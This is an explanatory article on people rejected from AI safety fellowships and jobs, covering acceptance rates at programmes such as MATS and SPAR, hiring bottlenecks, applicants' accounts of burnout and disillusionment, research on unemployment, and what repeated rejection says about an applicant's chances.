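# Burnout and disillusionment among people rejected from AI safety careers

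## Why are so many people who want to work in AI safety turned away?

AI safety is the work of preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. It includes technical research on AI systems, policy work in governments and think tanks, and the operations and "fieldbuilding" jobs (recruiting, training, running programmes) that support both. Many people try to enter the field because they have been persuaded that AI could kill or disempower humanity, perhaps soon, and that too few people are working to stop it. Far more apply than are accepted. Some are rejected repeatedly over several months, and some of them describe burnout, or disillusionment after being told that the field needed people like them.

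### The route in

Much of the recruitment has come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. EA took up AI risk early, and donors with ties to EA dominate the funding of the field's nonprofits, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. (Transformer's main funder is one of those donors.) 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with roots in EA, focuses mainly on AI risk, gives career advice and runs a job board.

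Newcomers typically meet the case for AI safety in a book or a scenario such as *AI 2027*, then take an introductory course. The best-known provider is BlueDot, whose *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes its free 30-hour course as the first step most people take. Course leaders and career advisers encourage people to consider changing careers, and those people then start applying for positions.

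Most people who want to work in AI safety first apply to fellowships, the common entry route. These are fixed-term programmes, usually mentored and often paid. Pivotal (2026) runs one in London that offers nine weeks of in-person research with an outside mentor, weekly help from a research manager and about 25 peers. Applicants fill in a main form, which takes most people under an hour, and a further section for each mentor, which takes 15 to 30 minutes. Shortlisted applicants do a video interview, a work task for the mentor and a personal interview.

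Fellowships also form a sequence. In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run such programmes, described the usual order for a researcher: BlueDot's course, then ARENA (a technical bootcamp), then SPAR (a part-time research programme), then MATS (a large, selective fellowship in Berkeley and London), then a junior research job. Employers know these programmes by name, and several came up more than once when Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, asked leaders how people should build their skills. The later programmes are hardly entry-level, though. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates from anecdotal evidence that the median entrant to a full-time paid fellowship has one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference, or something equivalent.

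How soon people expect transformative AI to arrive affects how urgently they try to enter the field. Someone who expects it within a few years has little reason to spend five years on a doctorate. Kairos (2026) reports that more people are dropping out of university for direct work, or leaving well-paid jobs to retrain quickly.

### How many get through

MATS has the fullest public record of admissions. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. In summer 2025, it accepted 4.3% of everyone who submitted a first-stage form, or about 7% of those who completed every stage.

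MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the number of applicants who reached each stage for summer 2026. It is part of an unsigned analysis of MATS application data. The analysis's stated purpose is to inform the design of the autumn round.

| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
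| Reached the third stage | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Made a mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

In the first screen, a language model removed only people who clearly fell short of a minimum. Language models then scored the remaining applications against rubrics, which eliminated 1,187 people, the largest cut of any stage. For empirical research, the most popular track, half the score came from research skills, 35% from technical execution and 15% from soft skills. MATS then multiplied the research skills score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentors' work, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant who earned eight out of ten on everything would therefore keep a total of 8 with directly relevant experience but fall to 6.4 with distant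 experience.

Mentors made the remaining cuts. Of the 189 people they ranked, 63 ended up on a waiting list. These 63 are the closest in the data to near misses, applicants who met the bar but lost out for lack of places. It is unclear how well the bar predicts later performance, and MATS (2026) calls selection from applications "fundamentally noisy". The odds also varied by track. About 6.4% of those who ticked empirical research got an offer, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy and 2.2% for compute infrastructure, although applicants could tick several tracks and an offer may have come through another one.

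Acceptance rates for other programmes are less precise. Pivotal puts its own rate at typically around 3% and the rate for similar programmes at 1–5%. A commenter familiar with the Future Impact Group, which runs a part-time programme, puts its rate below 2%. *Roadmap through AI safety programs* gives a guess of 3–10% for full-time paid fellowships. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring, says that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3%, citing Zurek's own research, which was then unpublished. All these rates count applications, so a person who applies to six programmes is counted six times, and the rates don't show what share of aspiring entrants never get in anywhere.

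### Is entry getting harder?

Applicants generally say that getting in has become harder. The Future Impact Group commenter agrees, saying that the programme was fairly accessible to beginners in 2023 and now rejects more than 98% of applicants. But an organiser at Pivotal makes the rough guess that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes have stayed about level for around two years, because places grew along with demand. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. In the organiser's view, the strongest applicants have become more exceptional, but the bar for the last person admitted has hardly moved.

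MATS's acceptance rate clearly fell between 2022 and 2025. What happened next is less clear, because the rate rose from 4.3% to 5.7% in a year when the applicant pool also seems to have grown. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,454 completed applications for what must be the summer 2025 cohort and 2,210 for summer 2026, but the two figures probably count different things. Seven per cent of 1,454 is about 100 places, and 100 is 4.3% of roughly 2,300, which would mean that about as many people *started* an application in summer 2025 as in summer 2026. If so, most of the apparent growth comes from the difference in counting, and the rate rose because MATS offered more places. That fits the Pivotal organiser's account fairly well.

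SPAR's recent numbers fit it less well. Kairos, which runs the programme, received 6,000 applications in its latest 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept "well over 500" people, or somewhat more than 8%. The number of places would have had to grow 2.5-fold in that time to keep pace. Kairos says that many of the extra applications are weaker and that the number of strong ones has grown more slowly, so strong applicants' chances have probably fallen less than the overall acceptance rate.

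More places are on the way. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest philanthropic funder, has given Kairos $50 million over two years. Kairos will use some of the money to expand SPAR and fund more workshops and university groups, and some to set up an incubator for new organisations and a shared database through which programmes can pass on promising candidates. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year, a change it announced with its first autumn round (MATS, 2026). Most of this expands training, which also sends more people into the job market.

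### How a shortage and mass rejection coexist

That job market is small. Zurek, Kairos and Constellation all expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, though the number of fellows may be lower, since one person can finish two programmes in a year. Kairos and Constellation estimate that the field has a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles. The 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 AI safety and security postings in the three years to March 2026, or about 1,200 a year across all levels of seniority. Many jobs are never posted on a job board. One fieldbuilder guesses that organisations fill 30–50% of paid roles through referrals, volunteering that turns into paid work, and other routes closed to outsiders.

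Few advertised AI safety jobs are visibly meant for beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 roles open on 17 June 2026 at eight AI safety organisations. It counts only 6% of them, about four jobs, as open to early-career applicants, because the title included a word like "junior" or "fellow" or the description asked for no more than two years' experience. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is limited to one day and to organisations whose job listings a program can read. Most of the other titles didn't indicate seniority, and only 11 of the 69 descriptions named a minimum number of years (the median was four), so some of the unmarked jobs may well have been open to beginners.

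The best account of why employers hire this way comes from John Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so an organisation with few senior people cannot take on someone who needs training, even if it can afford the salary. It looks for people who can set their own direction from the first week, and it relies on references from colleagues it already trusts because a bad hire would take up scarce supervision. Each senior post left unfilled therefore means several fewer junior posts. Teichman's interviewees also expected AI to make this worse by reducing demand for junior technical work within two to five years. Juniors often accept a coding agent's output even when an experienced engineer would notice that it is badly designed.

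AI safety employers are short of different people from those they turn away. According to Zurek's review, they lack research managers, senior operations staff, people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and grantmakers. The fellowships mostly produce junior researchers. Zurek had been in the field for four months when she wrote the review, and it relies heavily on material from MATS and a few other prolific organisations. But BlueDot heard much the same from more than ten hiring managers, who wanted people able to lead work on their own.

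Applicants for non-research jobs are often turned away because they lack context, meaning familiarity with the field's ideas, people and organisations. Kairos and Constellation report that non-research postings draw hundreds of applications, but often only zero to five applicants meet the core requirements of commitment to the mission, general competence and "meaningful AI safety context". They counted roughly seven fellowships for generalists (people whose skills lie outside research and policy), with about 300 places a year. Other generalists have to gain context through friends or in a job that already requires it.

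Career changers with long track records face this too. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* (2026) draws on 18 interviews with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with people involved in hiring. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post. Five of the seven people involved in hiring described screening questions about values that in practice rewarded familiarity with the community: which events a candidate had attended, which programmes they had completed, and whether they knew the vocabulary. Three organisations admitted that they found credentials from elsewhere hard to assess. The sample is small, and most of the career changers came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, so it probably over-represents people with a grievance. Still, one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who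 looked ready to advance. That is hard to reconcile with "zero to five" unless the two are applying different standards, and context is the most likely difference. Other recruiters had met candidates with impressive CVs who did poorly in work trials, so some rejections do reflect ability.

Zurek reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have places for, so a lack of room doesn't fully explain the rejections. Either reviewers find fewer acceptable applicants than the totals suggest, or they miss some because they have thousands of applications and a few minutes for each. She thinks the field is probably losing promising people this way.

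### Money or mentors?

If supervision is the limit, more money will not help much in the short run, and most of the organisations that have written on the question take that position. Kairos and Constellation wrote, "Our bottleneck isn't funding or ideas, it's people." Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes donors hoping to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, with most of the money waiting on a tiny number of advisers who can judge what to fund. Both texts are also recruitment notices for the kind of people they call scarce, which is a reason for some caution. But Coefficient Giving's spending is consistent with this view. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports a $160 million grant to a single new research organisation, Resolution, which is Coefficient Giving's largest ever grant for AI safety.

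Some would-be researchers see the problem as a lack of money, and say they would start alignment research tomorrow if somebody paid their rent. One proposal for reducing the need for mentors is the research bounty, in which a funder posts a question and pays anyone who answers it well. Mentors have replied that checking the answers would also take expert time, and that an hour of that time produces more research when spent on a fellow. Would-be researchers object that a bounty pays only after nine months of work, and their rent is due before then.

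Both complaints can be true, because the money does not reach everyone. Zurek estimates that well over half of the philanthropic funding for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving, which does not support whole categories of project. People whose work falls into those categories do lack money. For most applicants to fellowships and junior jobs, though, the evidence favours the mentorship explanation. Training a supervisor takes years, even when money for stipends is available immediately. Funders who might pay independent researchers directly also have too few experienced people to assess them.

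## What do rejected applicants say it does to them?

Applicants rarely learn which of these shortages led to their rejection. Most get a short email, and since 2019 some have written publicly about how a long run of rejections affected them. People who discuss these posts often use the word "burnout", but few of the writers apply it to themselves, and "disillusionment" better fits much of what they describe.

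The World Health Organization (WHO, 2019), in *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"*, defines burnout as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that a person has not managed successfully. Its three features are exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness at work. WHO does not class burnout as a medical condition. It restricts the term to work, so the definition does not cover someone who is only looking for a job.

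Some psychologists extend the term burnout to job seekers anyway, on the grounds that looking for work is itself work. Nonnis, Agus and colleagues (2023), in *Job Seekers' Burnout and Engagement*, interviewed 56 unemployed people in Sardinia who had been searching for almost four years on average. The interviewers asked what made them feel exhausted, detached or ineffective in the search, and what had the opposite effect. Software then grouped words that tended to occur together. Three of the groups matched WHO's features of burnout, which is unsurprising because the questions were about those features. The fourth was disillusion, which the interviewers had not asked about.

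In AI safety, disillusioned people have stopped believing in the community that encouraged them to apply, or in their own chance of helping. This can happen without exhaustion, and an exhausted person may still believe in both. *You're not burning out because you're tired*, an EA post from February 2026, describes exhaustion without this loss of belief, though it isn't about rejection. The writer had overridden their own reluctance for a long time, for too little reward, until they could still intend to work but didn't do any.

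### Accounts from 2019 to 2025

*After one year of applying for EA jobs*, published under a pseudonym in February 2019, describes 20 applications made in twelve months by someone with a strong academic record. None led to an offer, though the applicant dropped out of three processes and one employer decided to hire nobody. The jobs were in research on the long-term future, EA movement building and grantmaking, and only a few concerned AI. The hours listed add up to about 300, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and the applicant guessed that searching for vacancies and researching visas would double that. One process took 50 hours and ended after a second work test. For four of the applications, employers paid for some of the applicant's time.

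The applicant found the rejections mentally hard and warned that the process could foster resentment towards EA. At times the movement had seemed to say that their earlier plans for doing good were probably not the best ones, and that it badly needed people. After twenty applications, the message seemed to be "we meant capable people. Not you." The applicant added that nobody had literally said this and that it was inaccurate. The applicant's post has the highest score of any listed under the *Rejections* topic on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Many readers evidently thought it worth reading, though the votes don't show how many had similar experiences.

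Successful applicants could spend a lot of time and money too. One commenter on the post had won a place on the research programme that the applicant had spent those 50 hours applying to. The commenter had logged at least 220 hours on changing career in 2018, and had spent between 10% and 50% of their available savings on one trip to San Francisco for advice and contacts.

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) is milder in tone. Its writer had spent four years trying to become a researcher in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Paul Christiano, an established researcher, funded nine months of this. Two funds then refused further support, and the writer, who lived far from the research hubs and wanted to stay there, knew of no organisation that would hire a remote worker. The writer blames nobody else and lists their own mistakes, such as chasing results before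 learning the basics of machine learning and jumping between projects without building up much experience. After four years of doing "what I should do", they planned to try what was fun, mainly software, where it is at least clear whether something works. They had lost belief in their own prospects as a researcher but still believed in the field. In the post's full title they urge others to stay, and within a year they were coordinating admissions for AI Safety Camp, a research programme.

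Ávila published *On failing to get EA jobs* under a pseudonym in April 2024, after 18 rejections from jobs and internships, most of them related to AI safety. Most of the rejections came in the first round, which surprised Ávila because many of the programmes were meant for people at the start of their careers. Ávila took full responsibility for the results but wanted a sentence explaining the main reason for each rejection, "even if it's hurtful". Late decisions added to the strain because they left little time to find housing or another job.

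Ávila published the post while still waiting for answers, fearing that a job offer would remove the motivation to write it. By June, Ávila had received about nine more rejections and three acceptances. People tend to write such posts at a low point, so the first version alone gives a gloomier picture than the whole search would.

The time spent on applications has not fallen. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) records 22 hours spent on one unsuccessful application to MATS: four on the general form, 13 on sections for particular mentors, two on a coding assessment and three on a work test.

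A September 2025 post describes the effects of repeated rejection from EA jobs in general. Its writer, who had also been rejected repeatedly, says these applicants are used to doing very well elsewhere, so 20 rejections from work they care about damage their self-esteem. They begin to ask why EA organisations can't see abilities that universities and other employers recognised. Some have also acquired niche knowledge that is of little use in other jobs. Eventually some decide they can't do much good through a career and gradually withdraw from the community. The writer has seen "many" people lose hope this way, but gives no count. People who have drifted away are unlikely to write about it on the community's forum, so the posts probably under-represent this outcome. One commenter, who had never been a high achiever, wrote that they had "essentially no hope" if high achievers were the base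 expectation.

### How it differs in mid-career

Recent graduates mostly complain that they don't know what they did wrong. People with established careers say this too, but they write more about money, unpaid work and feeling shut out.

*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) is by a freelance web designer who decided to move into AI safety in late 2025 after watching a video about *AI 2027*. Career advisers told her that the field needed her skills and encouraged her to prioritise volunteering. For six months she treated her paid work "like a side project" while she redesigned a website for one AI safety organisation and an events page for another. By June 2026 she had promising leads but no contract.

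Marais was still hopeful, and her complaint is more about what it takes to enter the field than about rejection. She had heard "whispers of exploitation" from others trying to get in, but she names no case. She says that concerned people want to work on AI safety, that they have to work for free before anyone will pay them, and that people in the field expect them to make sacrifices for the cause. She accepts each of these on its own but thinks that together they let organisations take advantage of people.

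Several people who replied had faced the same obstacles. One said that her career mentor was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need to earn, and asked whether AI safety was selecting people who could afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. A commenter on *Stop applying and get to work* pointed out that people with dependants or heavy debts can't work for free. The late-career planner who wrote *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* had a job with a reduced workload, a supportive family and money for courses and travel, and could spend about a year developing ideas for what to do next.

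Earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate part of the income, is a common fallback for people who can't get in. A mid-career commenter on the September 2025 post said that it suits graduates better, because someone who has raised funds for charities for 14 years cannot easily become a highly paid executive. The same commenter felt that younger people who had attended EA conferences since their teens "own the EA networks", but admitted they hadn't checked who got the jobs. Under Marais's post, a hiring manager remarked that "senior" in a job title puts off talented young people and attracts "untalented old people". Another commenter objected that this hinted at ageism. The manager, who has more than 20 years' experience, replied that he only wanted a word that meant skill and not age.

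A woman left a 20-year aviation career in September 2025 with nothing lined up, and wrote about it in August 2026. She had applied for jobs, courses, advising and incubators in AI safety, animal welfare and global health, and saw a few encouraging signs but kept getting rejected. She could not tell whether she lacked expertise, was bad at networking, had chosen the wrong direction or just faced very strong competition. She needed to be a stronger candidate to get access to the programmes and people that would make her one. She mentions loneliness, doubt and fear, but rejection can't account for all of it, because she was worn out before she applied anywhere and says she left aviation without the mental space to imagine what came next.

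Interviews suggest that these cases are not outliers. In *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. But a former developer who described his failed attempt in *An AI safety career switch postmortem* (September 2026) told readers not to base decisions on his case and to look for a survey with a meaningful sample.

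### When everything seems to be at stake

People rejected from most professions can rest or do something else. A November 2022 debate on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, produced an explanation of why this might be harder in AI safety. The debate began with *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a response to a post that had advised people to choose their work based on how good they were at research. The response suggested that constant hints that one "might just not be good enough", and could never become so, were a large cause of burnout in the community. Its author did not know whether burnout was more common there than elsewhere.

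A commenter thought that rejection could end in a breakdown and described how. Someone who believes that AI will probably destroy everything of value unless people prevent it sees time spent on anything else as wasted, so a day off with family feels like a personal failure. If they also hear that they aren't good enough to help, quitting would mean abandoning the only thing that matters, but staying might distract better researchers and make the catastrophe more likely. Their remaining option is to become good enough, even if that harms their health and relationships.

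No one in the debate had data on how often this happens, but it fits an account by a former cybersecurity worker who left a job in autumn 2022 to retrain for alignment research, shortly before ChatGPT brought many more competitors. The writer learned from rejection emails that employers were receiving 400 to 700 applications per job, and swung between thinking it was time to move on and feeling it was necessary to work on AI safety "at all cost", because no other job could feel as important. The person who left alignment in 2020 also took AI risk seriously but seems to have quit without this struggle, so the belief alone isn't enough to cause it. Another participant worried most about people who work on alignment out of obligation and don't enjoy it, and thought that those who find it exciting might well improve with time.

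### Is it kinder to discourage people?

One commenter in the LessWrong debate disagreed that the field should stop telling people they are not good enough. He had tried AI safety research, judged himself below the bar and wished he had given up earlier. He thought he would have been better off if the field's guides had told people below a certain level not to try, though he wasn't sure he would have believed them. He was now happier in a relaxed, well-paid machine learning job, and he wanted career advice written for the reader's benefit as well as the cause's.

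Another commenter was discouraged in this way at a workshop in 2015, when a senior member of the community told him that he was probably not smart enough for alignment, mainly because he had avoided mathematics at school. By then he had been studying maths and computer science about two hours a day for almost seven months. Other senior people encouraged him to continue, and in 2017 the person who had discouraged him admitted to being wrong. The commenter added that he hadn't yet done much impressive research, so the retraction is weaker evidence of his ability than it seems.

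Others defended strict filtering. They argued that medicine and the military also reject most people along the way, and that bad alignment work can do harm. One participant argued that a field should search for exceptional researchers if each is worth a thousand good ones, but should train the people it has if the ratio is three to one. The commenter from the 2015 workshop agreed that filtering was important, but he had never heard people say "you might not be smart enough" so openly in any other selective community. He guessed that too many people were ruling themselves out.

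The two commenters were talking about different kinds of discouragement, since one wanted a published standard and the other had received a judgement of himself. Applicants give good reasons for publishing standards and odds. The 2019 applicant would have chosen applications more carefully if they had known how competitive the jobs were, and Ávila asked programmes for statistics on past rounds. Personal judgements are riskier, especially early on. Another participant had heard from researchers that six months of work is barely enough to judge someone's output, and that one to two years is more realistic.

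### What a survey found

The closest thing to systematic evidence is a survey of EA job seekers from August and September 2023. A mid-career professional ran it alone and without funding after EA organisations had rejected her for 15 roles. She received 91 responses and interviewed 19 of those people. Of the 84 who described how they felt about their search, 75 reported negative feelings such as stress, frustration or hopelessness, 10 reported neutral feelings and 5 reported positive ones. Some people were counted in more than one group.

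Lack of useful feedback was the biggest barrier for many interviewees. They had spent hours on work tests without learning why they failed, and when they asked, employers mostly offered praise. They could not tell whether they were being rejected for the same fault each time or for different ones. Some were running out of savings. Interviewees also often complained that "entry-level" jobs required a doctorate or ten years' experience.

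The researcher's notes suggest that silence and form letters also made people slightly antagonistic towards the employer. Interviewees appreciated any personal feedback, even when it taught them little. The most useful feedback she received herself came from a charity incubator, which told her bluntly that she had not been creative enough in her final interview. She therefore gave up the idea of founding a charity, felt relieved and concentrated on finding a job.

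The survey cannot show how common distress is among people rejected from AI safety. Participants came from two EA Slack channels, a career-support organisation's Discord server and 80,000 Hours' LinkedIn group, where people still searching are probably over-represented. Their interests ranged from AI safety to animal welfare and climate change. The survey asked about feelings in an open question and used no clinical measure, so "stress" could mean anything from a bad week to serious illness. Most people dislike looking for a job, and without a comparison group the survey cannot show whether these applicants found it worse than others do.

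### How much of this is ordinary job hunting?

Research on ordinary job seekers describes many of the same problems. According to *Testing a Self-Compassion Intervention Among Job Seekers*, people looking for work often get little feedback apart from rejections, and those who spend more time searching report more distress. Long runs of rejection are also common. One contributor to the EA Forum's 2023 *Rejection thread* was rejected about 100 times after university, including several times by top consulting firms, and thought rejection was harder "when you have more than just a job riding on it".

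Unemployment worsens mental health by a fairly small amount on average. *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment* (Sterud, Lunde and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 studies that followed people over time. Unemployed people had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and distress than people in regular work, by 0.19 standard deviations. If symptoms follow a normal distribution, the average unemployed person has worse symptoms than about 58% of employed people. Symptoms eased when people found work again. The reviewers rated the certainty of these findings as low.

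*The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) found that unemployed people's wellbeing was 0.32 standard deviations lower overall, but 0.76 lower among those out of work for more than a year or two. The long-term figure fell to about 0.53 when two results calculated by a different method were left out. The paper also found that low wellbeing predicted later unemployment more strongly than unemployment predicted low wellbeing, so some distressed job seekers were already distressed before they lost work, as the aviation worker may have been. These figures don't transfer directly to AI safety applicants who still have a job or a university place. They apply better to people who quit work to retrain and then spend a year or more without finding anything.

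The complaints about money also have parallels in research on unemployment. *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (2005), a meta-analysis of 104 studies, found that unemployed people's mental health depended more on resources such as money, social support and a structured day, and on how central work was to their lives, than on their qualifications or demographic group.

Unemployment research has found a mild version of the LessWrong mechanism. Paul and Moser (2006), in *Incongruence as an explanation for the negative mental health effects of unemployment*, compared how much people valued having a job with whether they had one. People with a mismatch, such as unemployed people strongly committed to work, tended to be more distressed, but the correlation was only 0.19, which accounts for about 4% of the differences in distress between people. This research measured ordinary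 attachment to work. Believing that the future of humanity depends on one's job is a far stronger commitment and could plausibly hurt more, but nobody appears to have compared AI safety applicants with other job seekers. In June 2026, a post on the EA Forum invited people to take part in a survey on the psychological challenges of high-impact work, which might allow a rough comparison if enough rejected applicants took part.

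## What does a rejection show, and when is it worth applying again?

People often console rejected applicants by saying that when programmes take only a few per cent of those who apply, even a good candidate should expect a long run of rejections, and that the run shows little about them. Whether that is true depends on how unequal applicants' chances are and how well selectors can tell who would do good work.

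### How much ten rejections show

Suppose every application has a 3.5% chance of success, regardless of who sends it or how their earlier applications went. The chance of being rejected 30 times in a row is then 0.965^30, or 34%. About a third of people who applied 30 times would be rejected every time through bad luck alone, and their next application would still have a 3.5% chance of success.

Now suppose that applicants differ. In an invented example, 20% are strong and have a 15% chance of success with each application, while the other 80% have a 0.6% chance. The average is still about 3.5%. A strong applicant has a 20% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.85^10), and a weak one has a 94% chance (0.994^10). If 1,000 people each send ten applications, about 39 strong applicants and 753 weak ones get nothing. Someone rejected ten times who doesn't know which group they belong to therefore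 has about a 5% chance of being strong (39 in 792).

| Rejections so far (illustrative) | Chance of being in the strong group | Chance that the next application succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 18% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 14% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.8% |

On these numbers one or two rejections mean very little, but ten mean quite a lot.

Applicants' chances also vary widely. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides 1,683 applicants for empirical research in summer 2026 into fifths by application score. Mentors ranked 28.7% of the top fifth, 8.4% of the next, and 3.0%, 2.7% and 0.9% of the lower three. Some of the gap exists because the score decided which applications most mentors saw, but higher scorers also did better among the applicants whom mentors saw.

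Programmes disagree about applicants more than the invented example suggests, since it assumes that a strong applicant is strong everywhere. Yeedrag, the blogger who spent 22 hours on MATS without getting an offer, also didn't get into a part-time programme called MARS, but did get into Astra, ERA and SPAR. SPAR had first sent a rejection, but two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised and got in touch, and it turned out that there had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is by an applicant who joined the autumn 2026 cohort after rejections from Astra, from OpenAI's safety fellowship and from eight of the nine MATS mentor teams they applied to.

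Both writers got in somewhere, so their stories make persistence look more rewarding than it usually is. A commenter on *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships* had been rejected from every fellowship they applied for over at least five years. Yet politicians had cited that person's work in parliament twice in the previous year, so someone can be rejected every time and still do useful work. The calculation above gives the chance of getting in with the current application. That chance can be low because the applicant is weak, because their experience is far from what the mentors study, or because their CV is hard to follow.

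The stage at which someone is rejected also tells them something, though people who select applicants disagree about how much. One employer advised anyone who never gets an interview to build skills for about six months before trying again. A MATS mentor replied that screening CVs is very noisy. He sets a ten-hour work task and accepts many people who look mediocre on paper. At ERA, a summer fellowship on existential risks including AI, interviews also changed the ranking of candidates considerably. ERA had planned for about 20 fellows but took 31 because so many applications were good. It would have rejected some of those 31, with the same applications, if it had kept to its original number.

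### Can selectors tell who would do well?

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' coding test scores with admission decisions and, for those admitted, with mentors' later ratings of their work. It measures how well the test predicted admission using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction. In the three cohorts before summer 2026, the AUC was 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78, but the correlation between admitted fellows' test scores and their mentor ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. Applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in, but mentors did not tend to rate them higher than other fellows.

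The rest of the application predicted ratings somewhat better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* adds education, background knowledge and, for the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as publication record and motivation. Together these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings across the three cohorts. MATS summarizes this as less than 25%, but two of the three figures are higher. Each estimate uses several features and only 55 to 67 fellows, so some of the apparent fit is chance. The ratings are also a rough measure. Mentors scored four separate qualities, but the scores mostly rose and fell together, as if each mentor had formed one overall impression.

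MATS concludes that applications can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". This should comfort applicants who narrowly missed out, since the difference between them and the last person admitted probably means little. There is weaker evidence that applications can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, because mentors rated only fellows whom MATS had admitted, so the data can't show how rejected applicants would have done. Mentors rarely ranked low scorers, which shows that they agreed with the scoring system, not that those applicants would have done badly.

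Looking only at admitted people can also make a useful test look useless. Someone admitted with a poor coding score must have impressed the selectors in another way, perhaps with excellent research, while someone with a top score may have got in with a thinner record. If the two then do equally well, coding scores will not predict ratings among fellows, even if coding skill helps and the test would separate good from bad candidates in the whole pool. The near-zero correlations are therefore a good reason not to rank finalists by coding score, but a weaker reason to think the test is uninformative about the other applicants.

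One comparison did include rejected applicants. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a mentor team for the summer 2026 cohort and gave applicants a five-hour research engineering task, designed independently of MATS's scoring. According to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, 87 people completed it. The team then rejected 80, most of whom were not on any other mentor's list either. The correlation between MATS's application score and the task result was 0.05, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.26. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so their application scores were too similar for this to be a strong test.

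The scoring also missed some people whom a mentor wanted. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* mentions 14 applicants who failed the central scoring but were trainees of Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs his own admissions based largely on a work task. Mentors ranked eight of the 14, mostly through Nanda's process. The group is tiny and atypical, but it shows that applicants could fail the central scoring and still impress an experienced researcher who had seen more of their work.

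Evidence from outside AI safety is mixed. Yale EA, a student group, found no link in two years of data between its interview scores and how engaged people became after its introductory fellowship, though it too could observe only the people it had admitted. Another programme's analysis found that people who scored better in interviews also did better in its discussions.

### Do people do better the second time?

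MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* finds that mentors ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants in summer 2026, compared with 6.2% of the 1,633 first-timers. If applicants' chances never changed and everyone kept applying, people with a past rejection would instead do slightly worse than newcomers, as in the table above.

MATS attributes most of the gap to returning applicants clearing the earlier stages more often, but its figures only partly support this. Among empirical applicants who reached the mentors, 25.9% of returners made a list, compared with 14.6% of first-timers, so mentors also seem to have preferred returners.

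An average rejected applicant would not necessarily more than double their chances by trying again. People who came close or have since improved are probably the most likely to reapply, and those who did badly may never do so. MATS asked only whether someone had applied before, so it couldn't separate improvement from self-selection. It recommends recording how far each person got last time.

*My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes a case where improvement seems the better explanation. After being rejected in earlier rounds, the applicant wondered whether applying to more mentors would have helped. In 2024 they interviewed with twelve mentors and got offers from five. The mentors were most interested in two of the applicant's recent projects, one on making models forget dangerous knowledge and one on testing how well models act autonomously. The applicant concluded that the earlier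 applications had mainly lacked this kind of research experience.

### What an application costs

Applying again is easier to justify when it takes little time, and the first form is usually quick. MATS estimates that its first form takes one to two hours, and only applicants who advance face reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an application that took 35 to 40 hours in total, including two on the first form and ten preparing for an interview, a stage that only people close to an offer reach.

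How much this protects weaker applicants depends on how early a programme makes its cuts. Yeedrag had spent 19 of those 22 hours before any mentor showed interest. In summer 2026, most people who sent MATS the short form got past the first screen to at least one further stage.

Programmes can also underestimate how long applications take. ERA asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on its form, but 17 of the people it accepted later reported spending an average of 6.8 hours, with a range from one to 20. ERA called its request a mistake. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, by a MATS fellow who had several rejections first, points out that an applicant who spends 20 minutes considering each of ten mentors has used over three hours before starting to write. Programmes often set deadlines on the same weekend, which makes good candidates look worse and favours people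 without a full-time job.

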